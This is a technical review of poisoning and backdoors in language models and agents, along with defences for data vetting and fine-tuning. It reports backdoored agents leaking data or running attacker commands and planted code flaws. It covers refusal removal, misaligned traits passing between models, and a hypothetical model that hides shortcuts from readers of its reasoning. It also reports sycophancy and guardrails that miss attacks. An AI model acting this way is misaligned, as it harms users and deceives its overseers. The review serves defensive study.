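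The researchers ran the training data through four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, and the models did badly. None flagged more than 8% of the examples in the dataset attack. The one that flagged the most also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench data, because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. One guardrail did catch 69% of the poisoned WebArena examples from the environment attack, with no false alarms. That would still have left more than 370 poisoned examples. In the dataset attack, 225 had been enough to produce some leaks, though the remaining examples might not make the attack reliable.

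A detector that looked for unusual activity linked to the changed weights caught every attack in the checkpoint test, but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the data used to teach the detector what normal activity looks like. They also used GPT-5 models to classify agents' actions as they happened. GPT-5 mini made no errors on WebArena, but on τ-Bench it missed every attack and flagged 89% of harmless actions.

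Agents have legitimate reasons to send data to a server, so any check has to take into account what the user asked for. Letting an agent contact only approved servers would have blocked this leak, but the researchers point out that a backdoor could use other tools the agent has, for example to delete data or change someone's permissions.

The attack also worked on larger models. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, attack success was 47% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and above 99% for those with 7, 14 and 32 billion. These models are small compared with the leading models of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier agent would respond to the same data.

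### The price of altering a checkpoint

A person can alter a published model without a research laboratory. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear did it in about an hour for less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"; Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account. Paxton-Fear first trained an open-weight model to write code in a different style, and it kept using that style even when told to go back. Ten training examples were then enough to make a model regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's system. The flaw also appeared in answers on unfamiliar subjects. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones, which fits the gap between the 3-billion-parameter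 model and larger models in the same family in the τ-Bench experiments.

Antipov calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger. If the model regularly wrote flawed code, a customer reviewing a sample would have had a fair chance of noticing. The account also gives no success rate, so the demonstration is better evidence of how little an attack costs than of how well one can stay hidden. Antipov also describes an earlier experiment that is closer to a true backdoor. David Kaplan, head of AI security at Origin, built a model that, when working on drug-development tasks, stole data by quietly sending it out through an email tool.

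Choosing a model from a particular developer offers little protection. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security company AISLE, Mada describes planting a backdoor in five open-weight models with different architectures, using one small LoRA adapter for each. The backdoor made the models insert malicious code when they worked on certain software projects.

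Flawed code does no damage until it runs, but a coding agent can run commands itself, often on a programmer's own machine, before a person has a chance to catch the problem. In *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 report from Microsoft's security researchers and its AI red team (staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both make coding agents run an attacker's commands. Boisvert and colleagues tested these two routes, among others, on agents with less power over the computer they run on.

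An attacker may not need to train anything. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model. The method involves no retraining, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, so even a complete record of training jobs would not show the change. The inventory therefore needs to cover everyone who can overwrite a stored checkpoint, including staff and contractors who have nothing to do with training. Microsoft also found that frontier agents can spot such edits when they inspect the weights.

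### Mistakes inside developers' own pipelines

A model can pick up unwanted behaviour without an attack. Developers have published several cases in which their own staff changed a model by mistake, and these cases involve different rows of the inventory.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This in effect made ChatGPT's users raters, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the new reward, along with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. The usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers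 thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), which reports the company's safety tests, describes two errors in the training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were too willing to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a dataset meant to prevent this. Early versions also sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in one of Anthropic's published experiments, because transcripts of the experiment were in the pretraining data. The company noticed both problems during testing and trained the model further to correct them.

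As the missing dataset shows, an inventory of the data used in a run can look complete when a safety dataset is absent, unless someone compares it with a list of the data that should have been used. The transcripts are a different problem, because no outsider wrote them and nobody intended them as training data. Anthropic had published them for other researchers.

Mistakes in the training code could be harder to notice. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its answer. Suppose a developer means to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the code mistakenly penalises it for mentioning them in its reasoning. The model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them, and anyone who read its reasoning would think it was taking fewer.

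The published mistakes were all visible without a secret cue, and developers found them because they studied the models closely and had records of what they had changed. A customer who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually has much less information about it.

### What has turned up outside laboratories

Models without refusals are common and easy to find. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reported more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, with "abliterated" in their names. The word means that someone has removed the model's refusal direction. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads. Because the count relies on names, it probably includes several versions of the same model and misses models that had their refusals removed but have other names.

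The supply will probably continue as new models appear. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale for harm'* (2026) reports that researchers there and at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

Someone who downloads an abliterated model knows that its refusals are gone, but cannot easily tell whether the uploader changed anything else. Harabor and colleagues point out that every such model has different weights from the original. Simply comparing the two files will therefore show a difference whether or not the uploader added a backdoor.

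As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a covert behavioural backdoor deliberately planted in a widely used model. Researchers built the backdoors described above to show that it was possible. The lack of a confirmed case is somewhat reassuring, since people have had access to powerful open-weight models for more than three years. But it is fairly weak evidence that no such backdoor exists, because a backdoored model behaves normally almost all the time, few users look for backdoors, and an attacker who planted one would have good reason to keep quiet.

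In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests. The figure rose to 27% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, a politically sensitive subject in China. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this on purpose, and suggested that the flaws might be a side effect of training it to follow the government's positions. If so, training can accidentally make harmful behaviour depend on a cue, and an investigator who finds such a pattern can't conclude from it alone that someone attacked the model.

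Ordinary malware in model files is a separate problem from planted behaviour, and it has confirmed cases. Some file formats for storing weights can also contain program code, which runs when someone loads the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models of this sort on Hugging Face. The code attacks the computer that opens the file, and the model may be normal. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoored model has learned a conditional instruction and contains no malicious program. A malware scanner, or a file format that stores only numbers, can stop the hidden code but not the learned behaviour. News reports sometimes call both kinds of file "backdoored models", so a count of malicious files on Hugging Face should not be taken as a count of models with planted behaviour.

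## Vetting the training data

Developers have to examine the training examples because a malware scanner cannot predict what a model will learn from them. The usual checks, roughly in order of increasing effort, are to confirm where the data came from, remove duplicates and look for outliers, run content filters, and have people read a sample. If the trained model later misbehaves, developers can also try to trace the behaviour back to particular examples. The checks need to be more thorough if a small amount of bad data can change the model.

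### How many poisoned examples are enough

Developers train larger models on more text, so larger models would be harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers do need a fixed share, in what was then the largest set of pretraining experiments on poisoning.

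Earlier studies planted backdoors at several stages of training, and often reported the amount of poisoned data only as a share of the total. Souly and colleagues cite two from 2023 that concern later rounds of training. Wan and colleagues poisoned the instruction data for T5, a Google language model, and needed as few as 100 examples to make it treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. Rando and Tramèr instead poisoned the human ratings used to train a reward model, so that it scored harmful answers highly when a trigger was present. Reinforcement learning could then teach the language model to give those answers.

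For the 2025 study, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text to teach the models a simple backdoor, which made them produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

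They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when the tokens in a text are harder to predict. A perplexity of 50 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

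A second set of experiments directly varied the share of poisoned examples, from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the share. Putting many poisoned examples in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

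Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with compliant answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect cue, so an ordinary refusal test would have missed the backdoor.

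The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% attack success rate, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The success of the harmful-request backdoor also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, although GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more of them than Llama did. The researchers could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of how its service trains models. A curve fitted to the fine-tuning results suggested that the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is so slow that it is hard to distinguish from no growth.

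Smaller training steps raised the number of poisoned examples needed, and the simple rule held when the poisoned examples were spread at random through the data. The study also tested only simple backdoors, in models that were small by the standards of 2026. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the model. Many attackers would find it harder to get documents into a training set than to write 250 of them.

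Developers therefore cannot rely on adding clean data to dilute poison. They also cannot assume that fewer than 250 poisoned examples are safe. That figure comes from a pretraining backdoor that produced gibberish, and fewer than 100 examples were enough in some of the fine-tuning runs.

### Source, duplicates and outliers

A source check compares the data a developer received with what the supplier published, and identifies who could have added to or changed each part. It can catch an altered copy, an unknown contributor or a batch that nobody can account for. It works less well for material that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset, which is far more than the share needed to poison their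 13-billion-parameter model.

A source check also cannot rule out mistakes in a trustworthy supplier's data. Its most lasting benefit may be the label it attaches to each example. A developer who keeps those labels through every later processing step can use them to find the rest of a batch when one example turns out to have a problem.

Removing duplicates stops the simplest form of poisoning, in which an attacker submits one example hundreds of times, but it does much less against varied examples. Each poisoned pretraining document in the experiments above began with an excerpt from an ordinary document and continued with its own random gibberish, so removing exact copies would have left nearly all of them in place. A search for short, rare phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents might have found the trigger, but it would also have flagged names, slogans and legal boilerplate.

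Outlier detection looks for examples that differ from the rest, such as text that a language model predicts unusually poorly. It should catch gibberish, but Souly and colleagues warn of false positives, because real datasets contain a lot of odd material such as product codes, misspellings and broken tables. Fluent poisoned examples on the same subject as the clean data are harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that most of the filtering methods tested found none of 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones.

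### Content filters

A content filter is usually a classifier or a language model that looks for harmful text. It is well suited to the openly harmful data that did the most damage in the 2023 experiments, and it would have a good chance of catching the compliant answers in the Llama backdoor. The filter needs to judge the request and the answer together, because deleting every example that contains a harmful request would also delete the refusals, leaving the model with fewer examples of the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

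Filters miss examples whose harm depends on context, as the guardrail models did in the dataset attack on agents. They also miss harmless answers that teach a model to stop refusing, as when an automatic filter flagged none of the altered requests. Filters also can't detect missing data, such as the safety dataset that Anthropic accidentally left out of an early version of Claude Opus 4.

### Reading a sample

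People can notice problems that nobody thought to build into a filter, but they can read only part of a large dataset. If a share p of the items is bad and a reviewer reads n items at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad item is approximately

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 250 of 10,000 items are bad, or 2.5%, the chance that 100 randomly chosen items are all clean is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. A reviewer who reads 100 items therefore draws at least one bad item about 92% of the time. If 250 of 1,000,000 items are bad, or 0.025%, even a reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen items draws a bad one only about 22% of the time.

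Drawing a bad item helps only if the reviewer recognises it. The last column below assumes they recognise one in five.

| Items in the dataset | Bad items | Items read | Chance of drawing a bad item | Chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 100 | 92% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 10,000 | 92% | 39% |

A reviewer must read the same share of the data to keep the same chance of finding poison, so a larger dataset means more reading. If Souly and colleagues are right, the attacker's work stays about the same as the dataset grows. One person reading 10,000 items at one minute each would need about four weeks of full-time work.

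Source labels can reduce the amount of reading needed. Suppose the developer already distrusts one contributor, who supplied 5,000 of the million items, and all 250 bad items are among them. Reading 100 of that contributor's items at random would find at least one bad item more than 99% of the time.

One bad item in five may be optimistic for some kinds of data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict how training on a dataset would change a model's behaviour outside the dataset's subject. Across 64 datasets, the researchers were right 63% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. A frontier model scored 86% on the same datasets. The datasets came from a project that looked for unexpected effects, so people may do better with ordinary data, and better still with crudely poisoned data.

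Ye and colleagues describe a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The data looked ordinary, and Anthropic learned only after release that it had made the model more dishonest. It would be sensible to have a capable model read the whole dataset and predict side effects, and to have people read the items it flags and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is the only way to estimate what the model misses.

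### Tracing behaviour back to examples

When a trained model behaves badly, a developer will want to know which training examples were responsible. Training data attribution methods try to identify them. *Concept Influence* (2026) divides these methods into two broad families. Empirical methods retrain the model on different subsets of the data and compare the results. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect of retraining without doing it.

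The best-known gradient-based method is the influence function, which *Traceprop* (2026) gives in this form:

I(z, z*) ≈ −∇L(z*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z* is the output under investigation. ∇L is the gradient of the loss on each, and H is a matrix that describes how the training gradient changes with the weights. The formula estimates how the loss on z* would change if z counted for slightly more in training. A large negative value means z probably made z* more likely.

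The formula is hard to apply to language models. For a model with a billion weights, H would have a billion rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. It also notes that methods that rely on repeated retraining require too much computation even for moderately sized models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further evidence that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the actual effect of removing or reweighting examples in training.

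A high score is therefore a reason to suspect an example, but the developer still needs to retrain without it to confirm the suspicion. For a small fine-tuning job, it may be easier to retrain with one source left out at a time. With five suppliers this takes five extra runs, and the developer can use the results directly to decide whether to keep using a supplier. Ordinary record-keeping tools can show which source each example came from, but *Traceprop* points out that they don't give attribution scores.

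Tracing also has to start from an output that someone has seen. It can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Subliminal learning

All these checks are easier when a bad example looks different from a good one. When a model wrote the data, a person may not be able to see any difference. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that does not mention it.

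In their main experiment, the researchers made a teacher by giving GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt stating that it loved owls. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, discarded answers that did not fit a strict numerical format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Training on numbers from a teacher without the prompt produced no comparable change.

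Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned: it sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. They had this model write lists of numbers and removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time. The rate was below 1% for students whose teachers had been trained on secure code or on insecure code written for a class.

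A more realistic test used written reasoning about school mathematics problems. The researchers removed wrong answers and any reasoning that GPT-4.1 rated as possibly misaligned. This discarded 56% of the misaligned teacher model's output, but a student model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

The researchers give several reasons to doubt that the filters missed subtle references to the trait, although this remains possible. The number lists used only 16 different characters. People who read the most common answers found no such references, and neither did a language model. Putting the same lists into the model's prompt, without training on them, did not change its favourite animal.

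### Why the starting model matters

The effect appeared reliably when the teacher and student started from the same model and was usually absent when they started from different models. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and reportedly share a starting point.

A toy example shows why this could happen. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and raising b strengthens its preference for owls. Its numerical output is 3a + 0.2b. The teacher is a copy with b raised by 1, so its numerical output is 0.2 higher. The student starts from the original weights and trains to match the teacher's numbers. Each weight changes in proportion to its effect on the output and the 0.2 gap, so a rises by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and b by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, both multiplied by the size of the training step. The rise in b slightly strengthens the student's preference for owls. In a student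 from another family, whose numerical output is 3a − 0.2b, the same training would lower b.

The general argument has the same form. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and J the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

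Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the data is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single small step. The theorem helps explain the direction of the effect but does not predict how strong a trait becomes over thousands of steps.

Choosing a teacher from another model family reduces the risk but does not remove it. In experiments with small image classifiers, Cloud and colleagues found that a student could also acquire a teacher's hidden abilities if the two models started out behaving alike. Developers often train one model to imitate another, which could create that similarity.

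Researchers are still working out how the data carries the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, considered two explanations. The teacher's numbers might reflect real associations, as when a model that loves cats writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Or they might reflect meaningless, accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights, then started both teacher and student from that noisy model. If real associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This favours accidental connections, although Hadley and Gultepe do not claim that these are the only cause. That explanation also fits the finding that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. If it is right, reading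 the data would not reveal the trait, however carefully it was done.

### Finding a trait nobody can read

Several detection methods from 2026 use the model itself to inspect the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) introduces SALVE, which searches for a readable prompt that would account for the dataset. In the standard experiments, SALVE reliably found prompts that named the teacher's trait. In some settings it did so even when ordinary training had failed to pass the trait on. The theory behind SALVE concerns teachers given their trait through a prompt, and a trait acquired through training may be harder to put into words.

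In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) compare several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune one copy of the starting model on each dataset and record how its weights change. Different tasks should change the weights in different ways, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change them in much the same way each time. Their method, STIFLE, averages the changes and then scales down the directions in which they vary between datasets.

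For example, suppose the average change is 10 along a direction for coding skill and 1 along a direction for the trait. The average alone would point mostly towards coding. But if the variance across datasets is 25 for coding and 0.01 for the trait, dividing each average by its variance gives 0.4 and 100, so the result points mostly towards the trait. The full method does this for all directions at once, using the inverse of a covariance matrix.

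The developer can then exaggerate the change along the resulting direction, see how the model behaves, and remove that part of the update if it is unwanted. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without specifying in advance what to look for, and removing them had almost no effect on task performance. But the method always returns some direction, even if there is no trait to find. It also needs several varied datasets from one teacher, and it could miss a trait that is useful for the tasks or affects only some of them.

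Questioning a student can also help reveal behaviour that its teacher hides. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 models that other researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. They trained students on these models' answers to ordinary requests, then questioned both. With the most direct prompt, the teachers disclosed the behaviour 22% of the time on average, while the students did so 65% of the time, counting only the checkpoint from each run that disclosed it most often. Removing every example that visibly showed the behaviour did not significantly change the result, but most of the gain disappeared when the student was built on a different base model from the teacher's. The hidden behaviours were more complex than a favourite animal, which makes it less likely that subliminal learning is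 limited to trivial traits.

The same study tested ways to pass on a teacher's mathematical skill without its animal preference. Two methods kept the gains in mathematics and greatly reduced the preference. One repeated a smaller set of distinct examples more often, with the total amount of training unchanged. The other, inoculation prompting, added to the training examples an instruction that calls for the trait. Only inoculation prompting requires the developer to know what the trait is.

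### Learning from several teachers

If a developer has several datasets for the same task, the intended skill should appear in all of them, while a fault may appear in only one. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) use this difference to limit the damage from any one dataset. They fine-tune a separate teacher model on each dataset and have the teachers jointly write new answers, one token at a time. They then train a fresh student model on those answers.

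The result depends on the rule for combining the teachers' predictions. If one teacher gives the next word "owl" a probability of 60% and another gives it 1%, averaging them gives about 30%. A stricter rule takes the lowest figure, 1%, and then rescales the probabilities of all the words to add up to 100%. Narang and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps a change from the original model only if every teacher moved the probability in the same direction.

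With that second rule, a student learned its teachers' shared habit and ended its answers with a joke 86% of the time. Its preference for the teachers' favourite animals rose by only about half a percentage point. In another test, four teachers learned to identify a user's intent, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The students identified the intent 86% to 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the original model, and gave bad advice in 2.5% to 5% of their medical answers. Simply pooling the datasets preserved the skill but kept more of the bad advice.

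Requiring every teacher to agree can also discard something useful that one source omitted. Narang and colleagues therefore tried requiring only three of the four teachers to agree. The number of bad medical answers out of 80 then rose from 1 to 13 to 36 as the number of bad teachers increased from one to three. An attacker who supplies data under several names could create the same problem. The medical teachers were also less independent than real suppliers would be, because those with the same role trained on the same data and differed only in the run's random settings.

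In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoning survived all the data-level filters they tested. They conclude that developers should also audit the model after training, since a dataset that passes every check may still have poisoned it.

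## Preserving safeguards during and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a team needs to protect them even if it has vetted every example. A team that controls its own training run can use gentler settings, mix in safety examples, restrict how the weights change, or repair the model's safeguards after training.

Fine-tuning runs vary greatly in how much protection they need. Seth and colleagues built the SafeTune software library to compare many of these methods under the same tests. They fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data, which gave 16 combinations, and measured the average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful prompts. The rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Mathematics data lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while the Dolly instructions lowered it by between 26 and 44. Code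 data lowered it by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.3 in Qwen3-4B. A team can't predict from the subject of its data how much the refusal rate will fall, so it should measure the change before adopting an elaborate defence.

### Gentler training settings

Smaller steps, larger batches, fewer passes through the data and LoRA all tend to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. In the 2023 experiments, harsher settings nearly tripled Llama-2's harmfulness rate after training on Alpaca. Li and colleagues tested an extreme case, an attack that overfitted two models to ten harmless questions and answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 74% to 6% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 100% to 22% in Qwen3-4B. That is a good reason to watch for overfitting, but the attack doesn't show how much safety an ordinary team would gain by stopping training a little earlier.

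Gentle fine-tuning settings are not enough by themselves to preserve safeguards. All the losses that Seth and colleagues measured came from a single pass with LoRA. Yet when Li and colleagues ran a single LoRA pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95%. The two studies used different data and test prompts, and their opposite results suggest that the settings alone determine little about whether safeguards survive.

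### Mixing in safety examples

The most direct way to protect refusals during training is to add a term for them to the loss:

minimise over θ: L_task(θ) + c · L_safe(θ)

L_task is the usual loss on the new examples, L_safe is the loss on harmful requests paired with refusals, and c sets how much the refusals count. In practice, a team can simply mix safety examples into its dataset and adjust their share instead of setting c. It would be sensible to also include harmless requests that sound alarming, paired with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything with a suspicious word in it.

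*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes Lisa, a more elaborate method from 2024, which alternates between training on the task and training on safety examples, with a penalty for moving the weights too far. Li and colleagues tested it by training models on 1,800 examples of a sentiment task mixed with 200 harmful examples. Lisa reduced the share of harmful outputs only from 89% to 78.5% in Llama-3.2-3B and from 90% to 77.5% in Qwen3-4B, although it didn't hurt accuracy.

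*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on a harmless task, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the attack success rate from zero to 15.4%. Lisa lowered it only to 12.0%, while the task score fell from 99.4 to 94.3. Lisa was also one of seven training-time methods that barely beat plain fine-tuning in SafeTune's tests. Plain mixing takes less computation, and these comparisons did not test it separately, so they are not evidence against it.

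### Restricting the update

Another approach is to let the model learn the task but prevent changes in directions that matter for safety. SaLoRA does this for LoRA adapters. The team first finds a set of directions in a layer's output that are important for safe answers, and stores them as the columns of a matrix U, each of length one and at right angles to the others. It then trains the adapter in this form:

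W + (I − UUᵀ)BA

W, B and A are the same matrices as in ordinary LoRA, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying by I − UUᵀ removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along the protected directions. If an adapter would add (3, 4) to the output and the protected direction is (0, 1), only (3, 0) is added.

In the harmless Alpaca run, Llama's refusal rate was 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. Ordinary LoRA had done no damage there, so the test left little room for a defence to help. When Li and colleagues made 5% of the data openly harmful, SaLoRA lowered attack success from 96% to 84% for Llama and from 94% to 88% for Qwen. They scored only refusals in this test, so it doesn't show how the restriction affected task performance. The weak protection fits the earlier evidence that safety does not occupy a separate region that a team can isolate.

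Restrictions on the loss or the gradient have worked better. The constraint on an answer's opening tokens from "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reduced attack success on the database task from 15.4% to 3.3%. The task score fell by 0.9 points and MMLU by about half a point, and the run took an extra 15 minutes of GPU time.

SafeGrad compares gradients as training proceeds. Let g be the task gradient and s the gradient on safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

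g − (g · s / |s|²) s

The resulting step is at right angles to s, so to a first approximation it no longer increases the safety loss. SafeGrad recalculates s during training, so it can respond if task updates later turn towards safety-critical directions. In SafeTune's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 51.9% of harmful prompts after ordinary fine-tuning on legal data and 93.6% with this defence. Its score on legal questions was also 10.1 points higher with the defence, which is surprising for a method that restricts training, and the test needs repeating. Seth and colleagues ran each test once and label some of these results "SafeGrad/Vaccine", so it is not entirely clear which method produced them.

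### Repairing a model with one example

If fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards, a team can train the model briefly on refusals to restore them. Zhang and colleagues found that one well-chosen example was often enough.

They started with 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Let θ₀ be the original model, θ* the damaged one, and θ_w the model that results from training θ* on a selection w of those pairs. The best selection makes this sum as small as possible:

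KL(θ₀ ‖ θ_w) on harmful prompts + KL(θ* ‖ θ_w) on task prompts

KL measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ. The first term is small if the repaired model treats harmful requests as the original did, and the second is small if it still performs the task like the fine-tuned model. The full formula also includes a small penalty on the selection. The researchers limited the selection to one pair and trained the damaged model on that pair for ten passes, which took about a minute.

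| Model and fine-tuning data | Attack success: original | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, dialogue summaries | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair did not change either model's score on dialogue summaries, and it lowered scores on other tasks by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked on GPT-4.1, where attack success fell from 12.4% to zero, though it used ten examples because OpenAI's service does not accept fewer.

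Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the simple structure of the safety gradient. The gradient from a single general refusal pointed in much the same directions as the average gradient over the whole set, so one example could replace many. This explanation also fits the finding that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests after it stops refusing them.

How much the attack success rate falls depends on which refusal is used as the example. A Llama-2 model started with a rate of 95.2%. Each of three general refusals reduced it to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Using more examples added little safety and began to reduce task performance.

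The main weakness is that no score in the main comparison measures refusals of harmless requests. The repaired models refused harmful requests slightly more often than the originals had, so they may also have become more cautious in general. A team should check for this before deploying a repaired model.

### Repairing the weights without training

Other repairs edit the weights directly. Task arithmetic is the simplest:

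θ_new = θ_fine-tuned + α(θ_aligned − θ_base)

The term in brackets is the change that extra safety training made to a related model, and α sets how much of it to add. The calculation takes seconds, but the team needs both reference models. Seth and colleagues compared it with SafeGrad and with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the finished model to make harmful answers less likely. These are the average refusal rates on harmful prompts:

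| Model and fine-tuning data | No defence | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic worked well for mild drift but could not fully repair severe drift. The original models refused only about 80% of these prompts, so the highest refusal rates are well above the original level. They may include a good deal of indiscriminate refusal, which this average cannot show.

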